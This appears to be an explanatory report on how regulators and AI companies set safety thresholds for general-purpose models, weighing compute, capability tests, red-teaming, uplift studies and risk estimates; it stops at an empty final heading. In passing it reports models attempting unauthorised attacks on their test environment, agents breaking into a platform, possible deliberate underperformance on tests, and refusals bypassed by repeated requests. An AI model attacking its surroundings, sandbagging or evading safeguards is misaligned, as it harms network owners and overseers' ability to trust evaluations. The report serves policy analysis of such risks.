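# Setting safety thresholds for general-purpose AI from different kinds of evaluation evidence

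## What regulators have to decide about general-purpose AI models

A safety threshold for an AI model is a point, fixed in advance, beyond which a stated action must follow. The action may be further testing, stronger safeguards, a halt to release or the withdrawal of a model already in use. Such thresholds are now a practical matter for general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The European Union's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026, and California and New York have passed their own laws. Setting thresholds is difficult because regulators have no common scale for combining the evidence, which includes test scores, records of deliberate attempts to make models misbehave, experiments with human volunteers, incident reports, expert opinion and calculations of possible harm.

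### Why a general-purpose model cannot be certified like a product

The main definitions come from the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. *Article 3* of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be integrated into many other systems. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on these models adds a rule of thumb that a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (elementary arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The rule has exceptions, since a model above this threshold may lack generality and one below it may have it.

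*General-purpose AI models*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, contrasts general-purpose models with a model that finds faulty components on a production line. Certifying such a model is fairly simple. A tester collects a few thousand components, counts the faults that the model misses and compares the rate with what the factory can tolerate. The AI Act treats many single-use systems in roughly this way. The provider (the company that develops a system or model and puts it on the market) states an intended purpose, and a conformity assessment shows whether the system meets the requirements for high-risk uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists exam scoring, CV sorting and robot-assisted surgery among these uses.

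Nobody can collect a comparable sample for a general-purpose model. The same model may draft a letter or look for security holes in a hospital's network, and how well it does the second depends on the user's skill and the model's tools and safeguards. Other companies build it into products its provider has never seen. Users also keep finding better ways to prompt a model long after its release, so a certificate would cover only the uses that testers had thought of.

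For the most capable models, the Act therefore focuses on possible large-scale harm, which it calls systemic risk, rather than fitness for a purpose. A systemic risk is specific to the most advanced capabilities and can spread at scale through the products built on the models. It has a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples: cyberattacks, incidents with nuclear, radiological, chemical or biological material, AI that escapes human control, manipulation of people on a harmful scale, and dangers to fundamental rights. The Act defines "risk" on its own as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Hardly any test of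 an AI model measures either of these directly.

### Three decisions, three tolerances for error

Regulators face three separate questions about a model, and much confusion comes from using one cut-off for all of them.

One decision is classification, or whether a model falls under the stricter rules. Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's edition, a model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes a model has them once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The Commission may also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of 60 independent experts. A provider whose model crosses the compute threshold, or will cross it, must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue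 in the same notification that the model poses no systemic risk.

If regulators wrongly include a model at this stage, the company has to do some unnecessary testing and paperwork, and it can contest the decision. Wrongly excluding a model is worse, because the duty to look for danger never arises. Classification therefore doesn't need much evidence of danger, and the threshold should be cheap to measure, available early and set to include too many models rather than too few. Training compute is poor evidence of danger, but it meets these criteria quite well, since a company can predict it before training ends.

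Release is a harder decision. Regulators must judge whether the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable under a particular release condition, such as internal use, vetted access, a public service or downloadable weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). A model that is tolerable behind a monitored service may be intolerable as a download, because downloaded copies can't be recalled. Mistakenly refusing release also does harm, because it withholds a useful product, perhaps including tools that defenders would have used to repair their networks. Regulators therefore can't simply err towards caution when setting a release threshold, as they can with a classification threshold. They must base it on evidence about harm and safeguards as well as raw ability.

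*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies that models they never release publicly may still fall under the Act. Under the Commission's interpretation, a company can place a model on the market by using it internally, if that use is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU.

After a model is released, regulators have to decide whether new evidence, such as an incident, a newly discovered ability or a way around a safeguard, requires a change. Acting on a false alarm may take away a service that hospitals and businesses depend on, while waiting for certainty may leave a harmful model running. The decision is manageable because regulators can take steps short of withdrawing the model. When the evidence is too weak to justify withdrawal, they can reasonably ask for closer monitoring or the suspension of one feature, provided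 that the step is easy to reverse.

Regulators need different cut-offs for classifying a model and for deciding whether it can be released. A ban on releasing models trained with more than 10^25 operations would stop many harmless ones. If classification required the kind of proof that a release decision needs, a dangerous model could escape the rules because nobody had tested it yet.

### Evidence without a common scale

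A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or questions that testers score the same way for every model, usually as a percentage. Red-teaming is an open search, by people or programs, for ways to make a model behave harmfully. It produces either examples of failure or a record of attempts that found none. In an uplift study, experimenters compare how well people do a task with the model and without it. A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which testers measure how far a model can carry a multi-step attack. Incident records describe harms and near misses in actual use. Expert elicitation is a structured way to get probability estimates from specialists. A risk model is an explicit list of the steps from an AI model's capability to harm, with a probability or size for each step.

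If a model solves 80% of the tasks on a benchmark, and experts put the chance of a serious attack with its help at 2% a year, neither figure can be converted into the other. The methods also err in different ways. The benchmark score will be too low if the testers failed to bring out the model's best performance, and too high if the answers had leaked into its training data. A small uplift study gives noisy results, and experts who have read the same papers may all make the same mistake. A red team that attacks the public version learns little about what the model could do once someone has removed its safeguards. The incident record is empty before release, when the release decision has to be made.

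Some of the differences come from the testers' choices. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that OpenAI counted refusals as successes when it tested its GPT-6 Astra model. OpenAI reasoned that a model that declines a dangerous task may well be able to do it. Counting refusals as failures would have produced a lower capability score from the same answers. Martino Lena considers the choice defensible, but objects that OpenAI's report doesn't distinguish it from a technical finding. A regulator who compares two companies' scores without knowing how each treated refusals may mistake a difference in scoring conventions for a difference in capability.

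### The legal setting

*Article 55*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets out further duties for providers of models classified as having systemic risk. The provider must evaluate the model with standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art, including documented adversarial testing, but the article doesn't specify what results the model must achieve. The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and keep the model and its physical infrastructure secure.

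Most of the relevant providers use the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Under the Code, as summarised in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), signatories write scenarios of how harm could occur, run evaluations, and estimate the likelihood and severity of harm. They then compare the result with systemic risk tiers, which are measurable levels that each provider defines for itself, and leave a safety margin for error. They go ahead only if they find the risk acceptable. A provider that doesn't sign the Code must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. In both cases, the company decides whether to release the model, and no EU authority issues a licence beforehand.

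In connection with that decision, the Commission can demand documents and information under Article 91. *Article 92*, in the European Commission's edition, allows its AI Office, which supervises these models, to evaluate a model itself or through independent experts when the provider's information is insufficient or when the office wants to investigate a systemic risk. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which the Commission adopted on 20 July, mentions access to model weights and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logging that would record the tests.

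*Article 93*, in the European Commission's edition, lets the Commission request mitigation where an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk. It also lets the Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but sets no evidential test for these heaviest measures beyond the general condition that they be "necessary and appropriate". In urgent cases, where there is a risk of serious damage, the implementing regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market on a prima facie finding that the provider has broken the Act. The law therefore allows the Commission to act at several levels of proof, but does not specify what kind of evidence, or how much, meets each level.

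Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The European Commission says it prefers to start with technical dialogue with providers before using its formal powers. But the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, and added questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies prevent the theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

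The requests followed a series of security incidents at large AI companies, including one in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. On 11 September a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, reminded the companies that in extreme cases the Commission can "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) treats this as the first public mention of recall in connection with actual incidents. By late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed in response. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports this alongside an open letter in which three civil-society groups complain that the most demanding obligations depend on providers' own declarations and ask the EU to build the capacity to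 verify compute use and evaluation results. This matters for thresholds because, if a company supplies both the tier and the score compared with it, an outsider can't tell whether the model is safe or the company has interpreted the evidence generously.

American law puts numbers on harm instead. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain listed kinds. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 used a threshold of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the basis of amendments that brought it close to California's text, so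 the final law may not use the figure of 100. Regulators might base a threshold on such figures, but the figures give only the severity of an event, not the probability at which it becomes intolerable.

Sixteen AI companies made promises on that second point at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, when they signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds. Each company was left to choose its own thresholds.

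### An imaginary model file

In a hypothetical case, a company wants to offer a new model to the public as a service. Training the model took 3 × 10^25 operations. The company sends the regulator a file on the risk that the model will help people carry out cyberattacks.

| Evidence | Result | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber benchmark | The model solves 164 of 200 tasks (82%); the best earlier model solved 61% | Safeguards switched off |
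| Red-teaming | No success in 300 attempts to obtain help with an attack | Ten specialists, two weeks, safeguards switched on |
| Uplift study | 12 of 30 people break into a test network with the model, 9 of 30 without it | Volunteers with basic IT training |
| Risk model with expert estimates | A chance of 1 in 1,000 per year that the model contributes to an attack costing over $1 billion | 90% range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 50 |

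The benchmark score looks alarming and the red-team result looks reassuring, but they don't contradict each other, because the testers ran the benchmark without the safeguards and the red team attacked the model with them in place. The model may be very capable and protected by a strong filter, or ten people working for two weeks may not have been enough to find a way past the safeguards.

The uplift study had too few volunteers to settle the question. The group with the model succeeded 10 percentage points more often, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −14 to +34 points. The data are compatible with the model making no difference, and also with it more than doubling a novice's chance of success. The upper end of the harm estimate is 200 times the lower end, and a regulator might well accept the lower figure but refuse the higher one.

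This model is easy to classify because 3 × 10^25 is above the threshold of 10^25. More tests might narrow the ranges, but even perfect results would not settle whether the company may release it until somebody had decided what score or probability is too high.

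## The kinds of threshold and what each one measures

Regulators have to choose what to measure before they can decide what score or probability is too high. They can base a threshold on the computation that went into a model, what the model can do, its score on a test, or the probability and severity of harm. They can also rule out a capability or behaviour altogether.

| Threshold | What it measures | Distance from harm | Can an outsider check it? | Decision it suits |
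|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Arithmetic operations used in training | Very far | Fairly easily, from training records | Classification |
| Capability threshold | Something the model is able to do | Closer, but leaves out attackers and defences | Yes, with access to the model and skilled testers | Classification, and the safeguards needed for release |
| Safety-benchmark threshold | Score on a fixed test | Depends on how well the test reflects the capability | Easily, if the tasks and settings are available | Early warning before release, retesting afterwards |
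| Risk threshold | Probability and severity of harm | None, since it measures harm itself | With difficulty, because the whole estimate needs checking | Release and withdrawal, once estimates are good enough |
| Red line | Whether a forbidden capability or behaviour is present | Depends on what the regulator forbids | One confirmed case proves a crossing, but no test proves absence | Release and withdrawal |

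### Compute as a proxy

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) treats training compute as a proxy for a model's capabilities, and capabilities as a proxy for its risk. Compute therefore indicates risk less directly than capabilities do, but it is by far the easiest of the three to measure.

One reason to base a threshold on training computation is that much of the recent progress in AI came from training models with more of it, a pattern that researchers call scaling laws. A company also knows roughly how much computation a training run will need before the run begins, which is earlier than anything else about the model is known. A regulator can compare the company's figure with the number of chips and the hours they ran. An American executive order of 2023, since revoked, used a threshold of 10^26 operations to decide which companies had to notify the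 government and report their safety tests. The AI Act's threshold of 10^25 has a similar role.

The argument against a threshold based on training computation is that a very large model may be harmless while a smaller one is dangerous. Developers can get more capability from the same computation with better data or algorithms, so a fixed threshold becomes outdated. They can also let a finished model work longer on each problem, which improves its results without using more training computation. Researchers disagree about how long the scaling laws will hold.

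These objections count for less when compute serves only as an initial filter, as Koessler and colleagues recommend, though they would be decisive if compute determined whether a company could release a model. Under the filter approach, a company that crosses the threshold faces closer scrutiny and oversight and has to take some precautions, such as tighter security. A more serious problem is that the filter misses dangerous small models. A proposal by Anthropic (2026) would instead cover models capable enough to pose catastrophic risks, and would use revenue and spending thresholds to capture very large developers. But spending is also a proxy, and it would miss a dangerous model that was cheap to make.

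### Capabilities, scores, risks and red lines

A capability threshold is an ability that calls for extra safeguards once a model has it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found such thresholds in nine. Capability is more directly related to harm than compute is, because people can't misuse an ability that a model lacks. But the harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the ability, how skilled they are and how well their targets can defend themselves.

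Companies usually describe capability thresholds in words, which testers can't score directly. A safety-benchmark threshold uses a result on a fixed test instead. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies, includes one for cyberattacks. A model crosses this threshold when it can solve, with 50% reliability, offensive cyber challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Anyone with the tasks and suitable access to the model can check whether it has done so.

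An evaluation score may not show whether a model has the capability a threshold describes. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, some evaluations can help rule out a dangerous capability, but a model that succeeds at them may still lack it. For example, a model that can't write a simple exploit (code that takes advantage of a security flaw) probably can't attack a well-defended bank, but a model that can write one may still fail to do so.

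A perfect benchmark score also can't show how far a model's ability extends beyond the test. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI also worried that answers had leaked into the training data, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws.

A risk threshold limits the estimated probability and severity of harm. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a risk threshold for AI might limit how much a model may raise the probability that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. Whoever sets the threshold has to specify the type of harm, the period, the territory and the baseline for comparison. A 12-month period suits a company's planning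 but would leave out a biological weapon that took three years to develop.

California's figures for deaths and damage don't form a complete risk threshold because they lack a probability. Checking a risk estimate against a complete threshold is laborious because an outsider has to examine every assumption behind the estimate. Intelligence agencies, rather than the company, may hold some of the relevant facts, such as the number and intentions of attackers.

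A red line is a capability or behaviour that no safeguard can make acceptable. A regulator might forbid the release of any model that has copied itself to an outside server without permission. One confirmed copy would be enough to show that a model had crossed this line, but a thousand clean tests would not prove that it never could. Red lines should probably be few, since a company cannot solve the problem with better safeguards. The promises made in Seoul are weaker because they allow for mitigation.

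### Triggers and limits

Some thresholds trigger an inquiry or safety work, while others set the maximum acceptable risk. Company policies often use the same terms for both.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "critical capability levels", at which a model without added safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. It sets "alert thresholds" below these levels to give warning before a model reaches them. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company investigates. It may add safeguards, or move the threshold if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the critical level still distant. Moving the threshold is reasonable only because it serves as an alarm rather than a limit.

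Even the critical level is a trigger rather than a limit, because a model that reaches it may still go on sale if an internal governance body finds the remaining risk acceptable. The actual limit is that body's judgement. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the framework's latest version, criticises the policy for still relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

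OpenAI's handling of Astra shows the difference in practice. On 7 August 2026, the company announced that it couldn't rule out that the model had reached "Critical", its highest level of cyber capability (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached the level, and two days later it released the model broadly (*Safety overview*, 2026).

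The Critical threshold was therefore never a red line. OpenAI released Astra because it judged that the safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. Its evidence included a 91.5% refusal rate in tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards), but the announcement doesn't state a minimum acceptable rate. It was sensible to act in August merely because the capability couldn't be ruled out, since the main downside was delay. An outside regulator would need to know much more to judge whether the September release was safe.

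### Using risk to set capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues propose a division of labour between risk and capability thresholds. Their argument has three premises:

1. Risk thresholds are more principled, because they limit harm itself.
2. Estimates of AI risk are still unreliable, while capability tests give much less uncertain results.
3. A risk model can connect the two, by showing at what capability the risk would become too high.

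"Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI" concludes that companies should define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. It says regulators should work on risk thresholds too, since they have the most legitimate claim to decide how much risk society should bear.

Risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds partly because they can use the same units for different dangers. A company that measures both cyber and biological risk in expected deaths can hold them to the same standard, but if it writes a separate capability threshold for each, it may tolerate far more risk in one area without noticing. Fixing a limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to see a risk estimate and then decide that it is acceptable.

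One objection is that nobody agrees on the right limit. It depends on how much people value a life, or future generations, and how cautious they want to be when they know little. Other industries have not converged either. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable annual probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. They reply that companies already make these judgements whenever they release a model, without stating them. That is a good reason to make the choice explicit, but it gives a regulator no basis for choosing a number.

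Critics also compare general-purpose AI to electricity, whose suppliers can't foresee every use and aren't responsible for all of them. The reply is that the law already has ways to limit responsibility, and a regulator can specify which effects count. It could, for example, include attacks by malicious users but exclude job losses. I wouldn't add a special rule for AI here.

 

Choosing the baseline is harder. For an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, the relevant quantity is the risk the model adds. But if the baseline includes competitors' models, each company can justify a dangerous release by pointing to the others. Koessler and colleagues raise this problem but don't solve it. It matters in practice because Google DeepMind, when judging the remaining risk of a release, may consider whether similarly capable models with weaker safeguards are already available.

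The second premise, about reliability, is true but incomplete. Estimates of harm depend heavily on expert judgment because there are few past incidents to learn from. Capability tests avoid this problem by measuring what a model can do, which is easier than estimating harm. But someone still has to decide how much capability is too much, and that decision involves the same uncertainty about harm. Experts can, however, make it once, in public and with time for criticism, instead of repeating it under pressure before every release.

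A risk threshold also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Regulators could check the estimates or require outside assessors. They could also have different people estimate different steps of an attack, so that no single assessor produces the final figure. Capability thresholds create a similar incentive, since a company can get a low test score by testing half-heartedly.

The third premise is the weakest, because a risk model needs some of the same estimates that are unreliable according to the second premise. Koessler and colleagues accept that no model will cover every path to harm, and suggest starting with a few important scenarios and collecting data on near misses and small-scale harm. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to build the connection. For cyberattacks, they could calculate expected harm only by using illustrative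 values they had largely chosen themselves. For biological weapons, they found the evidence too thin to support a numerical threshold.

For these reasons, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. A company could keep a capability threshold that its risk estimates suggest is too lax if the capability has large benefits or the estimates seem untrustworthy. Some discretion is hard to avoid given the current quality of risk estimates. But unless the company has to explain its choice to someone outside, that discretion removes some of the protection against motivated reasoning that made risk thresholds attractive.

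### Risk tiers in the EU Code

Measure 4.1 of the EU Code of Practice sets out how a provider decides whether a systemic risk is acceptable. For each risk, the provider defines tiers based on what a model can do, and may add other measures, such as estimates of risk or a model's tendency to behave in certain ways. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the level the model has reached.

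The provider then explains how it will use the tiers to judge each risk and the overall risk, and why this will keep them acceptable. Finally, it compares the model with the tiers, leaving a safety margin. The Code allows other criteria where tiers don't suit a risk, except for the four risks it singles out: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

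Each provider defines its own tiers. METR notes in its template that the Code does not prescribe the tiers' definitions or their safeguards. Two companies can therefore both follow Measure 4.1 and stop at quite different points.

OpenAI has three cyber tiers. At the lowest, a model gives help equivalent to public resources, or material technical help with known methods of attack. At the second, it gives small organisations substantial help by removing obstacles to large-scale operations. At the third, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal. OpenAI describes the tiers as measurable, but to check the third, an outsider would need to know how many systems count as "many" and which count as hardened. METR's eight-hour test is much easier to check, though its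 connection to actual damage is less clear.

In OpenAI's May 2026 document, the third and highest cyber tier has the same wording as the company's Critical level, which Astra has reached. The Code requires a tier that the model has not yet reached, so OpenAI would need to define a fourth. The document gives no tiers for harmful manipulation, where OpenAI describes its approach as exploratory.

### How the company thresholds differ

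OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all publish thresholds for biological weapons, but their cyber thresholds are harder to compare. The wording of the thresholds comes mainly from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and its newer governance framework, the April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's framework, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July.

| Company | Cyberattacks | Biological and related weapons |
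|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: removes obstacles to large-scale operations, for example by automating attacks on reasonably hardened targets. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems unaided, or devises and executes novel attacks | Helps novices create known biological or chemical threats; at the next tier, helps experts develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the full production cycle of a biological threat unaided |
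| Google DeepMind | Gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm at severe scale; a lower level covers significant harm |
| Anthropic | No threshold in the Responsible Scaling Policy | Significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use known weapons; a second threshold covers replacing scarce specialists in developing new ones |

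Anthropic's cell is empty because Anterola and colleagues conclude that the company has no cyber threshold. This is true of its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy, but Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework, written for California's law, whose tiered system for evaluating capabilities covers cyber offence.

The biological thresholds are less alike than they look, because the companies measure a model's help against different baselines. OpenAI's baseline is the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind's is a world without generative AI. For new weapons, Anthropic gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example of its baseline. The same model could offer a lot of help compared with a 2021 search engine but much less compared with a 2023 chatbot.

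The consequences of crossing a threshold differ too. Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic doesn't commit to following those recommendations unilaterally, because a pause by one careful company could leave less careful ones to set the pace of development. That may be true, but the thresholds are less useful as limits without that commitment.

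These policies are still changing. Anthropic (2026) revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons in May. In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise its Preparedness Framework to cover safeguards across training and deployment.

OpenAI states its cyber thresholds mainly as capabilities, while Google DeepMind states its threshold as an outcome. A model can therefore cross OpenAI's High level without crossing Google DeepMind's threshold, as Anterola and colleagues observe. Suppose a model can automate complete attacks on reasonably hardened company networks, which meets OpenAI's description. If criminals already had plenty of other ways into such networks, the model might add only 1,000 successful attacks a year, at an average cost of $40,000 each. The extra harm would be $40 million a year,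 well below Google DeepMind's threshold if "severe scale" began at $1 billion.

A threshold defined by outcomes can be stricter than one defined by task performance. A model that wrote extremely convincing phishing messages might fail METR's eight-hour hacking tasks and still help criminals steal billions. Evaluators would find that it crossed the outcome threshold if they made a sound estimate of the harm.

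### Two hard cases

Suppose a developer takes a small general-purpose model, trained with 10^24 operations, and tunes it to attack the control systems of water plants. The model writes poor essays and fails most coding tests, but it is excellent at these attacks. Its training compute is below the EU AI Act's threshold. The Act's test of "high-impact capabilities" also fits it badly, because its general abilities are far behind those of the most advanced models. The Commission could designate it for having an equivalent impact, but only after someone noticed the danger.

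Company policies could also miss this model. OpenAI's governance framework applies to models that meet the legal definitions, while its Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on legal compute thresholds. Google DeepMind may check models behind the frontier for important changes, but the check draws on features such as size and general benchmark scores, which would look ordinary for this model. A risk threshold covers the model in principle, but nobody would estimate its risk without a reason to suspect a problem. For such models, a short test in each dangerous field after tuning would be a better filter than compute.

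Now suppose a company offers a model as capable as Astra only to 50 security firms it has vetted. The model still crosses the compute and capability thresholds, because restricting access changes neither its training compute nor its capabilities. But it may fall below a risk threshold, because fewer people can misuse it. Anterola and colleagues account for this by scaling their harm estimates down for restricted access and allowing them to rise for downloadable weights.

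Google DeepMind may skip its full capability assessment for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. It must first decide that the risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a critical level. Assuming the worst is defensible for a small trial, but skipping the assessment leaves the company and the regulator with less evidence when the company later wants to admit more users.

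Vetting also addresses only misuse by customers. It does not prevent someone from using stolen weights, or the model itself from taking unauthorised actions. OpenAI treats unauthorised actions by the model as a separate path to harm that exists even during internal development. It tested for them by giving models very hard hacking tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead. With production safeguards off, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such an attack in 56% of the tests that simulated the benchmark environment, and Astra attempted it in none. Astra is the more capable hacker, so a threshold based on capability alone would have rated it the greater risk.

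## What each kind of evaluation can and cannot show

Astra was better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's tests, but only Sol attempted unauthorised attacks. Before basing a threshold on a test, a regulator has to know whether the test measures what a model can do or what it tends to do, and how much a good or bad result proves.

### Capability, propensity and safeguards

A capability test measures the best performance testers can get out of a model. They usually switch off its safeguards, give it tools and keep trying, because a determined attacker would do the same. A propensity test measures what a model tends to do when nobody is steering it towards a particular result, for example whether it breaks a rule when a task is too hard. A safeguard test measures how difficult it is to get forbidden help from the model while its filters and monitoring are running.

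A safety threshold has to specify whether it applies to a model's capability, its safeguards or its propensity. Suppose a law forbade the release of any model that "assists cyberattacks", and a company had a model that writes working exploits with its safeguards off but refuses every such request from the public. The model would break the law if the wording referred to capability and comply if it referred to safeguards. If the wording referred to propensity, neither fact would be enough to decide, because the regulator would need to know whether the model attacks networks when its user has asked for something else. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) points out that showing a system can complete a task reveals little about when it will attempt it.

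Which kind of evaluation matters most often depends on how the model is released. Safeguards matter a great deal for a public service but much less for downloadable weights, because users can remove the safeguards. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, occasionally refused its hacking tasks, but testers got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times. For a model that a company uses only internally, propensity deserves more attention than it usually gets, because the model may cause harm without a malicious user.

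Testers can measure a model's abilities separately from its safeguards, as AISI did when it evaluated GPT-5.5's hacking ability (Digital Watch, *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*). The terms for these tests are less settled. In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, Vanschoren (2025) proposes that regulators classify models partly by "safety benchmarks", which are supposed to reveal harmful propensities. But one of the examples, AI Luminate, measures how well a model resists prompts written to draw out dangerous answers, which is closer to a safeguard test. A model could pass because its developer had trained it to refuse, and still be able to give those answers.

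### Why a success proves more than a failure

If a model breaks into a test network once, it can break into that network, and more runs would show how reliably. A failure has several possible explanations. The model may lack the ability, or the testers may have written poor instructions, given it the wrong tools or stopped too early. The model may also have recognised the test and done badly on purpose.

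Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, conclude that evaluations can set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but never an upper bound. They give the example of a cyber benchmark on which the first result greatly underestimated what GPT-4 Turbo could do. The model at first exploited only 5% of the memory flaws of a certain type. When other researchers gave the same model better tools and a better working procedure, it exploited 71% of the flaws at the first attempt and all of them with repeated attempts.

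Small changes to a model can also overturn a negative result. When AISI tested GPT-5.5, no model had completed Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing* reports that a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview then completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI had already tested an earlier version of that model.

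Barnett and Thiergart accept that negative results are still informative about misuse if the evaluators are better than the attackers at finding dangerous uses. Evaluators may have a version of the model without safety training, or may be able to train it further on the dangerous task, and amateur criminals have neither advantage. But a government's hackers might match the evaluators, and anyone who downloads a model's weights has much the same advantages as the evaluators. A negative result is therefore stronger evidence of safety for a closed model facing amateurs than for an open one facing states.

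How far a model falls short also matters, so "never an upper bound" seems too strong as practical advice. If skilled testers spend weeks on a model and it still can't repair a simple program, a regulator can be fairly confident that it won't run an attack on a bank next month. The regulator can't have that confidence about a model that fails at the last step of a simulated attack.

To show that a model hasn't crossed a capability threshold, a company needs both a test result below the threshold and an argument that the testers had enough skill and made enough effort to detect the capability.

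### Benchmarks

Testers usually score a benchmark automatically and report the average. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation of a Chinese model, uses ExploitBench, the exploit-writing test on which Astra scored 100%. It reports success rates with 95% confidence intervals.

A high score is evidence that the model can do similar tasks under the same conditions. The imaginary company's model solved 164 of 200 cyber tasks, which gives a 95% interval of about 76% to 87%. Its success rate on a much larger set of tasks written in the same way would probably fall in that range. But the interval accounts only for chance variation among similar tasks, not for ways a real attack differs from them, such as having to find the flaw first or avoid detection.

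Low scores on biology benchmarks used to be more useful for safety than high ones, because companies could help rule out serious risk by showing that their models did worse than experts. METR (2026), in a post by a co-author of a large uplift study, explains that this argument no longer works for most of these benchmarks. For example, OpenAI's o3, from early 2025, outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. High scores don't prove that the models are dangerous either, so a regulator learns little from them.

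Benchmarks typically miss whatever their tasks leave out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written with guidance from more than 100 experts, notes that models can often answer multiple-choice questions by using shortcuts, which inflates their scores. It also describes an experiment in which models trained to sound warm and empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable models, so a regulator who looked only at the scores would have missed the change.

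### Red-teaming

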